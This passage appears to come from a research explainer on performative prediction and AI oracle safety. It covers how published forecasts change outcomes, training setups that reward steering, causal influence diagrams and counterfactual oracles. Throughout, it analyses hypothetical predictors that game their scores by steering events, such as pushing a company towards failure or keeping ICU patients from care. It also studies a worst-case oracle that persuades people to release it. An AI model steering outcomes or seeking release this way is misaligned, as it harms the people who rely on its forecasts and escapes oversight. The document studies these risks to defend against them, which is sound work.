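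Philosophers disagree about whether the predictor has any reason to choose its hidden answer with the fund's reaction in mind. The fund relies on its own copy of the predictor, so the answer in the drawer can't cause it to sell. Causal decision theory judges a choice only by what it causes, so it treats the fund's behaviour as fixed. Other theories also count what a choice reveals, or what would follow if the same calculation gave a different result everywhere it runs. On those views, a predictor that answers 90% should expect its copy to have answered 90% too, and should count the sale as a consequence of its answer. Philosophers have disagreed about similar cases for decades, most famously Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor either fills a box with money or leaves it empty, depending on what it expects a person to choose.

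The disagreement matters here only if trained predictors reason in one of these ways. Rubi and Johannes hope that causal reasoning is the default, but note that both kinds of predictor would behave identically on historical data. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to control which decision theory a model learns, and doubt whether the concept even applies. Training could produce the same result without such reasoning. If developers tried several versions of the system while the fund kept copying the current one, a version inclined to answer 90% would cause the sale and receive the resulting score. Developers who kept the best-scoring version would be selecting for its effect on the fund.

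Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a model probably has to predict events in a world without any powerful AI systems, which would make it less useful for forecasting this one. Bengio and colleagues would instead train their predictor to treat the release of an answer as a change made from outside, which can affect only later events, and would never reward it for those effects. They intend this to prevent the predictor from choosing an answer because of how the fund would react, but the fund could still copy the system and sell.

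### One widely used predictor or many small ones

Predictors have less incentive to exaggerate when influence over an event is divided among them. Suppose the lenders in the company example respond to the average of several forecasts, each from a separate predictor with its own Brier score, and the other numbers stay the same. A single predictor does best by reporting 100%. With two predictors, each forecast changes the risk half as much, and neither predictor can improve its score once both report 75%, which leads to a risk of 70%. With ten, the reports fall to about 68% and the risk to about 67%, almost the same as under honest forecasting. The ten forecasts together have as much influence as the single forecast did, but each predictor has only a tenth of it and so gains very little by exaggerating.

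This advantage depends on the predictors being independent. If ten advisers to the lenders all use the same model, their forecasts rise and fall together. A developer who adjusted that model by trial and error, using scores from all ten, would again find that forecasting 100% scored best. Ten separately owned predictors would also settle on 100% if each treated the others' forecasts as tied to its own. Having many forecasting products may therefore offer little protection if most run on the same few models.

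## Which training setups let a predictor's influence affect its score?

Training can reward a predictor's influence only if its output affects the event and the event then affects an update or a selection decision. An update adjusts the predictor's internal numbers in response to a score. In a selection decision, the developers choose which version of the predictor to keep, copy or release. For example, a forecast can frighten a company's lenders and even bring the company down, but if the developers never score that forecast, the failure has no effect on how the system forecasts next time.

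Bengio and colleagues' rule against rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers covers predicted effects as well as real ones. For example, a developer could score the company-failure system against a simulation of how the lenders would react to its forecast. The system could then raise its score by alarming the simulated lenders, even though no real lender would read the forecast.

*Offline scoring* uses outcomes that were settled before the predictor produced its output, so the output can't have affected them. *Live scoring* uses outcomes that are still open when the predictor produces its output and that the output could affect. A sealed forecast of a future event fits neither definition, because the outcome is still open but the forecast can't affect it while it stays sealed.

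*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls the incentive to steer "present" if steering would improve performance, "revealed" if the system would learn to steer given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system actually steers. Publishing a forecast usually makes the incentive present, but the setup determines whether training reveals it.

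| Setup | Can the output affect an update or a selection decision through the event? | What training can reward |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of past events | No | Better forecasting only |
| New events, with forecasts kept secret until the outcomes are settled | No, unless the forecasts leak or the predictor can act in other ways | Better forecasting only, if the secrecy holds |
| New events, with published forecasts | Yes, through readers' reactions | Steering too, with some kinds of update |
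| Forecasts acted on before scoring | Yes, through the decision | Steering too, with some kinds of update; a single decision can have a large effect |
| Periodic retraining on data the deployed system has shaped | Yes, through the next set of training data | Accuracy on the shaped data, which can lead to a self-fulfilling forecast |
| Choosing between versions by their results in use | Yes, through the choice of version | Steering, even if every version was trained only on past events |

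Training on past events fully protects against the incentive only if developers also use past events for every selection decision. A team might train ten versions of the company-failure system on bankruptcies from the 2010s, then release whichever one best forecasts next month's failures. Selection would then depend on live events, even though the training updates were offline. Krueger and colleagues call offline training a common but potentially brittle way of hiding the incentive, since developers who don't know what is hiding it may expose it by changing another part of the setup.

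A forecast's content can influence the outcome even if the forecast itself stays sealed. Rubi and Johannes point out that people will want an answer to every important question, so if the first answer is sealed, they will ask again, perhaps in different words. If lenders read the second answer and it resembles the first, the developers will score the sealed forecast in a world that has, in effect, already reacted to it.

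A predictor's influence can also lower its score. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives the example of a self-defeating traffic forecast, which prevents the jam it predicts by sending drivers another way.

Live scoring is already routine in some commercial products. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next action and displays it as a suggestion. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on which suggestions users accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. The prediction can change the action, because a programmer who sees a plausible line of code may accept it instead of writing a different one. The product is meant to have some of this influence, but an acceptance counts the same whether the suggestion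 matched what the programmer was about to type or changed the programmer's mind.

### How the update uses the score

Scoring a predictor on live outcomes doesn't always reward it for steering them. Two training methods can use the same forecasts, outcomes and scoring rule and still push the predictor towards different reports.

In the company example, a report of q produces a true risk of f(q) = 0.4 + 0.4q, and the Brier score is −(q − y)², where y is 1 if the company fails and 0 if it survives. An *outcome-given update* treats y as a fixed number and moves the report in the direction that would have scored better on it. The derivative of the score with y held fixed is 2(y − q). After a report of two thirds, a failure therefore pushes the report up by 2/3 and a survival pushes it down by 4/3, before the developer scales both by a step size. Failures are twice as common as survivals at that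 report, so the pushes cancel. In general the average push is

2(f(q) − q),

which is zero only at two thirds, the honest report.

A *total-score update* follows the expected score as a whole, including the report's effect on the company. Its average push is

2(f(q) − q) + (2q − 1)f′(q) = 0.4 − 0.4q.

The extra part is the steering term derived earlier, and it carries the report past two thirds to 100%.

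Suppose both methods start from a report of 30% and move by a tenth of the average push at each step. After ten steps, the outcome-given update reaches 56% and the total-score update 53%. After fifty steps they are at 67% and 91%, and after a hundred at 67% and 99%. The total-score update is slower at first because, below 50%, its steering term pulls the report down, towards a world in which the company predictably survives. A developer who checked only the early steps would have little reason to suspect steering.

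*Performative Prediction* calls a choice "performatively optimal" if it is best when its effect on the data is counted. It calls a choice "performatively stable" if it is best for the data it produces, taking those data as fixed. Here 100% is optimal and two thirds is stable. The two would be the same if the forecast had no effect.

Ordinary supervised learning makes outcome-given updates. The developer stores each outcome as a label, and the software differentiates the scoring formula with the label held constant. By then the company has failed, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that a different report would have saved it. Treutlein and Hudson call this a "stop-gradient" in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, because the derivative leaves out the report's effect on the world. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that average updates of this kind converge to an honest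 fixed point if the forecast's influence is weak enough, the steps are small, and the starting report is close enough to that point.

Basic policy-gradient reinforcement learning makes total-score updates. The system draws its report at random from a range of possible reports, and training makes that report more likely if it scores better than usual and less likely if it scores worse. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same loop for language models, where the system writes an answer, another model scores it, and an optimizer adjusts the weights. The method uses only the score, not the formula behind it. But each report is published before it is scored, so the score includes the report's effect on the lenders.

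Suppose a system reports a 67% chance of failure for a hundred companies and a 100% chance for another hundred. About 67 companies fail in the first group, for an average score of −0.222, and about 80 fail in the second, for an average of −0.200. A policy-gradient update compares the scores that followed the two reports, so it makes the 100% report more likely. A supervised update instead moves each report toward the outcomes that followed it. It lowers the 100% report, because the 20 survivals pull it down and the 80 failures don't change it.

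On past events the difference disappears. The outcomes don't respond to the report, so f′(q) is zero and both methods lead to the honest forecast. (For language models trained by reinforcement learning to forecast real events, much therefore depends on whether the questions had already been settled.)

Reinforcement learning can also be adapted for live scoring. Oesterheld and colleagues mention decoupled approval, which separates the action a system takes from the action that gets feedback. In forecasting, this would mean drawing two reports independently, publishing one and scoring the other. The lenders never see the scored report, so that report can't score better by alarming them.

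A developer can also make supervised learning steer outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* lists algorithms designed to estimate how a model's predictions change the data and to optimise the total score, including that effect. Searching for the best training settings can have a similar effect. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if the search compares settings by their scores over a long live run, it will favour settings that lead to steering, even if every update within the run treats the outcome as fixed.

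A predictor's influence can still do harm under an outcome-given update. In the bank example, training can settle at an honest forecast of a 90% chance of failure, and the bank then probably fails. Treutlein and Hudson still prefer this kind of training, since the forecasts are honest and the system doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal. The bank's chance of failing then depends on where training happened to begin, which is better than a system working towards a run but still leaves depositors at risk.

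### When someone acts on the forecast

A forecast can have a very large influence on the outcome when someone bases a decision on it. Hudson imagines an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor that gives a single forecast for these patients has the following options.

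| Forecast risk of death | Extra care | True risk of death | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | −0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | −0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | −0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | −0.65 |

No forecast of these patients' risk of death can be accurate, because only forecasts above 70% trigger extra care, and about 90% of patients die without that care, compared with 20% who receive it. The best score comes from forecasting exactly 70%, which is as close to 90% as a forecast can get without triggering extra care, so the predictor scores best when most of the patients die. A policy-gradient method that tried enough different forecasts would tend towards 70%.

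Hudson notes that under gradient descent, the usual method in supervised learning, the forecast would not settle. When it is at or below 70%, most patients die and the updates push it up. When it is above 70%, most patients survive and the updates push it down. If the steps are small, the upward and downward updates balance when about five patients in seven go without extra care, and 70% of all the patients die. That equals the average forecast, so a routine comparison of forecasts with death rates would reveal no error. The training method never rewarded steering, but about 50 more patients in every hundred die than if all had received extra care.

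The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. Honest answers of 20% and 90% lead the doctors to give the care, and the predictor's expected score is −0.16. If it falsely reports a risk above 90% with extra care, the doctors withhold it, the forecast of 90% without care proves accurate, and the expected score rises to −0.09. As in the earlier example of a doctor choosing between two treatments, the predictor gains by pushing doctors towards the more predictable result, which here is death. (The conflict depends on the numbers. If extra care reduced the risk below 10%, survival would be the more predictable result and the predictor would gain by being honest.)

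Supervised learning would neither push the system towards the false forecast about extra care nor correct that forecast. If the system started out underestimating the benefit of extra care, no patient would receive it, so no outcome would contradict the error.

Hudson tested a similar arrangement with small neural networks. A simulated decision-maker read forecasts of the outcomes of eight actions and chose one, and the training updates accounted for each forecast's effect on that choice. Forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate, but accuracy across all eight actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When Hudson took a network that had already learned to steer the decision-maker and removed the part of the derivative that ran through the choice, steering declined. Hudson built that part in, so the experiment shows what total-score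 updates do when a developer uses them, but not how often ordinary training would produce the same behaviour by accident.

### Retraining and choosing between versions

Many developers collect data for a few months and then fit a new version of a deployed model, rather than updating it after every outcome. This can still produce a self-fulfilling forecast, even though each version is fitted to events that have already happened. If one version of the company-failure system always reports 30%, the companies fail 52% of the time, so the next version reports 52%. That forecast raises the failure rate further, and later versions report about 61%, 64%, 66% and so on towards two thirds.

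In the intensive-care unit, retraining in this way never settles on a stable prediction. A model trained on patients who received no extra care predicts a 90% risk of death, so the next patients receive extra care and only 20% of them die. A model retrained on those patients predicts a 20% risk, so the patients after them receive no extra care. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality*, repeated retraining may fail to converge, and when it does converge, the result can be poor or unfair.

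Retraining alone doesn't reward a version of the predictor for having shaped the data, because each new version treats the data as fixed. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow developers to record a prediction's consequences, if they become known, as ordinary observations in the data for a later training run.

The reward appears when developers compare versions by their results in use. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide from the reinforcement learning software project RLinf, recommends releasing a new version of a coding assistant after online training if users accept its suggestions more often than the old version's. Developers can repeat this choice quickly. Cursor reported in 2026 that it could turn user feedback into a new version of its Composer model, test it and release it in about five hours.

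Suppose one version of the company-failure system reports 67% and another reports 100%, and each publishes forecasts for its own set of companies. The exaggerating version has the better average score, −0.200 against −0.222, so with enough companies it will probably score higher in a comparison. Selecting the higher-scoring version would then preserve the exaggeration, even if it arose by chance and the developers never trained either version on live outcomes.

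The result reverses if the developers publish only one version's forecasts and privately score both versions on the same companies. If they publish the 67% forecasts, the true risk is 67% and the exaggerating version scores −0.333. If they publish the 100% forecasts, the true risk is 80%, and the version that reports 67% still wins, with −0.178 against −0.200. Both versions are scored on the same outcomes, so neither gains an advantage by changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a related result for a predictor that makes a long series of forecasts. Under some technical conditions, its average shortfall against the best possible forecasts of the same outcomes approaches zero only if its average error does too. If each rival is instead judged on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused, the comparison favours steering.

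Developers don't control every kind of selection. Hudson includes economic competition among the pressures that could produce steering even when training doesn't differentiate through a forecast's effect on events. Lenders might subscribe to whichever forecasting service has the best record, so a service that made companies fail predictably would gain customers. Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that adding an outer round of selection can make learners exploit their influence when they otherwise wouldn't.

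### Is careful credit assignment enough?

Credit assignment is the part of training that determines which outcomes count for or against which outputs. If developers never let an outcome count for or against a forecast that could have affected it, and follow the same rule when choosing which versions of the model to keep, training never rewards steering events. This may not fully solve the problem, however, and an oracle could still be dangerous even if its developers are careful.

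But a capable model might infer that influencing events would improve its score without ever being rewarded for doing so. From historical accounts of bank runs, market panics and rumours that came true, it could learn that trusted forecasts change people's behaviour, and it could recognize that it is now producing one. Bengio and colleagues even propose teaching their predictor about such effects by creating small, artificial situations in which its predictions affect what happens and adding the results to the training data.

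The dispute is over whether a model trained only on past events would later choose forecasts for their effects. Of the two imaginary programs described earlier, one reports its estimate and the other searches for the answer with the best expected score. If the company's fate is already settled, a proper scoring rule makes the honest report best, so both programs give the same number. If lenders will act on the forecast, the searching program would report 100%.

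Hudson lists this kind of search as one way steering could arise. A longer account of the same work, *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, treats a predictor that deliberately maximizes its accuracy as the most likely and most dangerous source of steering. Treutlein and Hudson describe a milder possibility, in which a model never learns to optimize outcomes because doing so brings no advantage on past data. The model may learn only to match its reports to its beliefs, and continue doing so when its reports start to affect outcomes. It would then look for a report that stayed accurate after publication, such as 67% for the company.

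The training data alone don't determine whether a system learns simply to predict or to search for outputs whose effects would improve its score. Search takes extra computation that doesn't improve accuracy on past events, which is some reason to expect the simpler program. That reason is weaker if developers build search into the system or also train it on tasks that reward choosing outputs by their effects. Careful credit assignment still helps, because a system that isn't rewarded for steering events would learn to do so only through unlucky generalization, whereas rewards from live forecasts would reinforce steering directly.

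In a comment on the longer account, Hudson doubted that training a predictor only on forecasts that can't influence events would reliably make it behave well when its forecasts can. Hudson suggested adding practice cases in which the predictor could influence simple AI decision-makers, and training it not to exploit them. A model might learn to behave well only in the practice cases, though Hudson thought that would be a somewhat unnatural way to generalize.

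## How do causal influence diagrams identify the incentive?

The calculations so far have relied on a reaction function, but a developer rarely knows how strongly lenders will respond to a forecast. Finding out who will read the forecast and what goes into the score is much easier, and a *causal influence diagram* needs only facts like these. It is a graph of cause and effect with marked nodes for a system's decision and for what it is scored on. Developers can use it to work out whether the system could raise its score by influencing a particular thing.

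Decision analysts originally used influence diagrams to help people make better choices. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use them to predict how a machine learning system will behave if training makes it good at maximising its objective.

A *decision node*, drawn as a rectangle, stands for whatever the system chooses, such as the probability it reports. A *utility node*, often a diamond, stands for the quantity the system maximises, which for a predictor is the score. Everything else, such as the lenders' behaviour or the company's fate, is a *chance node*. An arrow from the lenders to the company means that changing the lenders' behaviour could change what happens to the company. An arrow into a decision node instead shows the information the system has when it decides. The arrows cannot form a loop.

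*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) represents a question-answering system with four nodes: the query, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. An arrow runs from the query to the answer because the system reads the query before answering. Another runs from the answer to the world because people read the answer and act on it. The query, the answer and the world each have an arrow to the reward because together they determine whether the answer is correct. One of the paper's examples is a bankruptcy forecast much like the one for the failing company.

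The answer therefore affects the reward both directly and through the world, and these two paths match the two terms in the derivative of the expected score. The honesty term, G″(q)(f(q) − q), is the effect of changing the answer while the company's risk stays fixed. The steering term, G′(q)f′(q), is the effect of the answer changing that risk. Without the arrow from the answer to the world, f′(q) would be zero and only the honesty term would remain.

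### Useful control and possible control

The weather forecaster described earlier, in a town where it rains on half the days, can average no better than −0.25. A forecaster whom a wizard allowed to choose the weather could make it rain every day, forecast rain, and score zero. Control over the rain would therefore be worth 0.25 points. Decision analysts call this the *value of control*, and some of them explain it with a similar wizard.

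In 2019 Everitt and colleagues used the same idea to define an *intervention incentive*. A system has one on a variable X if

max over π and g of E[U] > max over π of E[U].

Here U is the utility, π is the system's policy (its rule for choosing a decision from what it observes), and g is a new rule for how X depends on its own causes. The condition holds if the system could do better by choosing both g and π than by choosing π alone. Equivalently, X has a positive value of control, the older term that the 2021 paper went back to.

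The condition is too broad to be a test for manipulation. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to bring that about. The weather forecaster likewise has one on the rain. The condition also covers variables that would only improve the system's information. For example, more accurate company accounts would raise a predictor's score, but only by helping it forecast better.

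An *instrumental control incentive* requires that the system can influence the variable and that this influence matters to its score. The definition puts one counterfactual inside another. Take a policy that earns the best expected score. Now imagine that the system makes the decision this policy recommends, but that X takes the value it would have had after some other decision, d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d changes the expected utility:

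E[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c].

X_d is the value X would have had after decision d, U(X_d) is the utility if X alone took that value, and c is what the system observed before deciding. A fair comparison has to hold luck fixed, so the 2021 paper puts all the randomness into separate background variables and makes everything else, apart from the decision, a fixed function of its causes. The model can then describe the same company in the same week, with the same luck, after a different forecast.

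In the company example, a report of 66.7% leads to a 66.7% risk of failure, and a report of 100% leads to an 80% risk. This table gives the expected Brier score for each report at each level of risk.

| Report | At a risk of 66.7% | At a risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | −0.222 | −0.178 |
| 100% | −0.333 | −0.200 |

Only the combinations that score −0.222 and −0.200 can happen. The best report is 100%, which scores −0.200. If the company had faced only the risk that follows an honest report, reporting 100% would have scored −0.333. The scores differ, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the company's failure. For the weather forecaster, the two scores would be equal because the forecast doesn't change the chance of rain.

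### Following the arrows

Developers can check whether a setup permits this incentive without calculating any scores. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. Value of control requires only a path from X to a utility node, after the modeller deletes arrows from observations that can't improve the decision.

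In the question-answering system, the decision is the answer. An arrow leads from it to the world and another leads from the world to the reward, so the diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world. Removing either arrow would break the path. (The 2019 paper also draws a counterfactual oracle, a system scored only when nobody reads its answer, in which one of the two is always missing.)

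In the 2021 paper's example, a university uses a predictor to estimate new students' grades from their gender and high school. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the high school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. The decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades.

The only arrow out of the predicted grade goes to accuracy, so no path from the prediction passes through the actual grade, and the predictor can't have an instrumental control incentive on the actual grade. Control over grades could still be valuable, since accurate prediction would be easy if every student got the same grade. The diagram also permits a positive value of control for education, high school and race, because each has a path to accuracy, but not for gender, which has no effect on grades in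 this imaginary group of students.

This result depends on what the university does with the predictions. Suppose it gives extra teaching to students with low predicted grades. The modeller must then add an arrow from the predicted grade to education, which creates a path from the prediction through education and the actual grade to accuracy. The software and the scoring formula haven't changed, but the predictor may now score better by steering extra teaching towards students whose grades would become more predictable as a result.

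The third system recommends posts to a user to maximize clicks. The posts affect clicks directly and also by changing the user's opinions. Because the arrows lead from the posts to the changed opinions and then to clicks, the diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users may be easier to predict, in which case the recommender could get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions. Controlling the user's original opinions could also be valuable, since they affect clicks too, but no post can change what the user thought before seeing it.

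To remove the incentive, they propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts still change opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the reward. The separate model must not learn from clicks that reflect earlier changes of opinion, so they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

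*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) bases the reward on the clicks the user would have given after seeing only inert posts, which change nobody's mind. Nobody can observe these clicks directly, but Carey cites work showing that, under certain assumptions, researchers can infer them from gradual shifts in users' behaviour. Carey sees proposals to prevent self-fulfilling predictions as the same kind of solution, in which the system chooses its answer as if that answer could not affect the outcome.

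This kind of solution removes a reason to influence the variable, but the system may still influence it. If the posts that suit a user's original opinions are also polarising, the recommender will still show them. Carey defines a separate *impact incentive* for cases like this. It exists when every optimal policy changes a variable substantially compared with some baseline policy, whether or not the change improves the score.

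### What a path proves

The criterion for instrumental control incentives is *sound*, meaning that it never rules out an incentive that exists. If a diagram is correct and has no path from the decision through X to a utility node, the system has no instrumental control incentive on X. If the arrows don't lead from the decision to X, then X is the same whatever the system decides, so replacing it with X_d changes nothing. If they don't lead from X to a utility node, changing X doesn't affect the utility. The two expected utilities are equal in both cases.

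It is also *complete*, meaning that whenever a diagram contains such a path, at least one system with that diagram has the incentive. The proof constructs a system in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the best decision is 1. If X instead took the value it has when the decision is 0, the rest of the path would copy that 0 and the utility would be 0. So no rule that uses only the arrows can safely rule out more cases.

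Completeness requires only one system with the incentive, which can be artificial, so a path doesn't prove that a particular predictor has the incentive. In the earlier Covid-19 example, a path runs from the forecast through case numbers to the score. But the predictor's best report, 50%, scores the same whether or not cases soar, so replacing the outcome with one that another forecast would have caused doesn't change the score. The predictor therefore has no instrumental control incentive, even though its forecast completely determines the outcome.

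Exact coincidences like this are probably rare. Everitt and colleagues mention Meek's theorem that if a causal graph permits two variables to be statistically dependent, they are dependent under almost all probability distributions. They think a similar result probably holds for incentives. But the theorem doesn't show how strong an incentive is. In the company example, the diagram is the same whether lenders respond strongly to the forecast or barely at all.

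A predictor can also have an instrumental control incentive when its best report is honest. Boeken and colleagues' score without an uncertainty penalty gives the company-failure system an expected score of −(q − f(q))², so its best report is two thirds, which scores zero. If the risk had been 40%, as it would be after a report of 0%, a report of two thirds would have scored about −0.07. This difference satisfies the definition, even though the system is reporting the truth and gains nothing by making the company's fate more predictable. An instrumental control incentive therefore shows that the outcome's response to the report affects the score, but not that the response makes a dishonest report more attractive.

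### Did the system intend the effect?

Tests of intention come closer to separating these cases. Carey builds on definitions by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and by Ward and colleagues. Suppose a system reports 100% when it could have reported two thirds. On these definitions, it intended to influence the company if reporting two thirds would have scored at least as well with the risk fixed at 80% whichever report it made. In the earlier table, two thirds scores −0.178 at that risk and 100% scores −0.200, so the exaggerated report had an advantage only because of its effect on the company.

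Carey adds a reverse test, which checks whether the exaggerated report would have done at least as badly as the honest one if it had lost its effect on the company. At a risk of 66.7%, the report of 100% scores −0.333, compared with −0.222 for the honest report, so this test also finds intention. (The full definitions look for the smallest set of variables that gives such a result.)

Under the score without an uncertainty penalty, neither test shows that the system intended to influence the company. No other report would score as well as two thirds if the risk were fixed at 66.7%. Two thirds would also beat any other report at the risk that the other report would create. In this example, the tests of intention distinguish steering from honest forecasting, but the instrumental control incentive is present in both.

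The arrows in a causal influence diagram can't distinguish intention from an instrumental control incentive, since Carey proves that both have the same graphical criterion. To apply the tests, a developer also needs to know how the system believes the variables are related numerically. This is easy for an imaginary predictor with a known reaction function, but much harder for a neural network whose beliefs aren't explicitly specified.

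### Training, use and several decisions

A system's diagram may differ between training and use. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compares ordinary supervised learning, where the answer can't affect the label, with a share-price predictor that gets its labels after people have traded on its forecasts. The predictor's diagram has an extra arrow from the answer to the state of the world, so the predictor has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. If a developer trains the company-failure system on past decades and then releases it to lenders, the arrow appears only after release.

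Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained in the ordinary way to keep acting as if its answer doesn't affect the label, even when it does. The system no longer receives a reward once training has ended, so they describe its utility as a kind of fiction that still predicts its behaviour. Of the two imaginary programs described earlier, the one that reports its estimate would behave as they expect, but the one that searches for the best-scoring answer would not. We can't tell from either diagram which program training produced.

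The theory also assumes that the system finds an optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues accept that this is almost always unrealistic, but argue that systems approach optimal behaviour as they become more intelligent. The diagram doesn't show how training uses the score. It is the same for total-score and outcome-given updates, but only total-score updates move the company-failure system towards its optimal report. Experiments are needed to show what trained networks learn.

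The theorems cover systems that make a single decision. This is enough for one forecast, or for choosing a complete policy in advance. For a series of forecasts, a modeller can fix how the system will answer later questions and treat those answers as chance nodes. Suppose today's answer affects what the bank asks tomorrow. A path then runs from today's answer through tomorrow's question and answer to tomorrow's score. If the system maximises its total score, this path permits an incentive to influence which questions people ask. If it maximises only today's score, tomorrow's score is not a utility node, and the incentive disappears. Fixing the later answers leaves out plans in which the system coordinates several answers. Carey outlines ways to extend the definitions to several decisions.

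The diagrams also assume causal decision theory. They therefore show no path from the hidden forecast to the hedge fund in the earlier example, which runs its own copy of the predictor. The diagram would miss the incentive of a predictor that treated its copy's answer as tied to its own. If the decision node instead represents the developers' choice of which version to train and deploy, and the fund copies that version, a causal path runs from their choice through the fund to the company and the score.

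### Missing arrows

Leaving an arrow out of the diagram can make a dangerous setup look safe, and watching the system run may not reveal the mistake. Everitt and colleagues describe two diagrams that give the same probabilities under every policy, although only one has an arrow from a variable X to the utility. If X affects the utility, only that diagram shows the incentive. To find out which diagram is right, someone would have to change X independently of the system's decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues likewise report in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model.

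Modellers may leave an arrow out of a diagram because they haven't thought of the influence it represents. Everitt and colleagues mention a demonstration that certain sequences of moves in a Super Mario game make it run arbitrary code. In principle, a game-playing system could use such a sequence to give itself a high reward without playing the game as its designers intended. A diagram of that system would probably show its moves affecting the character on the screen, but not the memory that holds the score.

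Combining too much in one node can also hide which safeguard is needed. A single node for "the outcome" covers both the event and the record of it. In the Polymarket bet on Myrnohrad, someone changed the map while the front line stayed where it was. A diagram with separate nodes for the front line and the map would show a path from the edit through the map to the payout. Protecting the front line would not block that path.

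Value of control is useful because it also identifies variables that the system isn't supposed to be able to influence. If such a variable could affect the score, overlooking a single arrow to it from the decision would hide a path from the decision to the score. For the grade predictor, these variables include the students' education and grades. For a predictor whose forecasts stay sealed, they include the company's fate and the file that stores the scores, so developers should check for leaks, tools and shared hardware that could connect the predictor to either.

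## Does scoring only unread answers remove the incentive?

A developer can stop a forecast from affecting its own score by keeping it secret until the event is over, but then nobody can use it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed keeping a few randomly chosen answers secret and scoring only those. They called the design a *counterfactual oracle*, because its highest-scoring answer is a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the answer.

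They assumed a worst case in which the system could be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, and being released would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle that maximised its reward would give that answer.

### How random erasure works

Suppose a developer asks for the chance that the company will fail within a week. After the system writes its answer, a random draw determines whether anyone will read it. There is, say, a 1% chance that nobody will, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.

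In the other 99% of cases, the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and the lenders read the answer afterwards. Nothing they do can change a reward that the system has already received. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits to see whether the company fails, and scores it with a proper scoring rule. The reward is therefore

R = I × S(q, y),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is the score for report q and outcome y. Only unread reports count, and an unread report can't affect the company, so a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy.

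In the company example, a published forecast of q leads to a risk of 0.4 + 0.4q. Suppose the risk is 50% when lenders see no forecast. After an erasure, the honest report of 50% has an expected Brier score of −0.25. The exaggerated report of 100%, which scored best when lenders read every forecast, now has a worse expected score of −0.50.

Making the draw after the answer matters because a system that can't predict the draw can't give careful answers when they will be scored and different ones when people will read them. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes the same arrangement for labelling data in general, where any case may become a training case after the system has handled it.

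This gives the design an advantage over training on past events alone, which can't distinguish the two imaginary programs described earlier. Under random erasure, the program that searches for the best-scoring answer would expect lenders to read 99 answers in 100, so it would report about 98%. After an erasure, that report would score −0.48 on average, and training would penalize the program for it. But lenders would read an average of 99 such answers before the first erasure made this correction possible.

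### Two diagrams, or one world drawn twice

Everitt and colleagues explain the design with two causal influence diagrams. In the diagram for answers that people read, an arrow runs from the answer to the world, but no arrow runs into the reward, which is constant. In the diagram for erased answers, the world affects the reward, but the answer doesn't affect the world. In neither case can the system increase its reward by using its answer to influence the world.

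A single diagram covering both cases would contain both arrows, which would form a path from the answer through the world to the reward. The design rules out an incentive along this path because the two arrows never operate on the same occasion, but the graphical criterion would still permit one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that influence diagrams are poorly suited to situations where one variable determines which other arrows exist.

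In another paper from 2019, Everitt and colleagues solve this by drawing the world twice, in a diagram called a *twin network*. People read the answer in one copy, which represents the actual world, and nobody reads it in the other. The reward depends only on the second copy, which the answer can't affect. The diagram shows what the developer wants the system to aim for. Random erasure is a way to train the system toward that goal, since developers can observe the unread world only by occasionally leaving an answer unread.

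The same idea works for a plain sequence predictor, which has no reward and simply continues a record of events. The developer adds a marker to the record whenever nobody read the forecast, and always asks the predictor what comes next on the assumption that the marker is present. With the marker, the next observation has the same probability whatever the forecast was:

P(next observation | history, marker, q) = P(next observation | history, marker, q′).

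Without the marker, an accurate predictor has to find a self-fulfilling forecast. In the company example, the right forecast is 50% with the marker and two thirds without it. The difference roughly measures how much a published forecast would affect the company. But to learn the two-thirds figure, the predictor needs records of what happened after forecasts were published, so training would again include live outcomes.

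### The 2017 experiment

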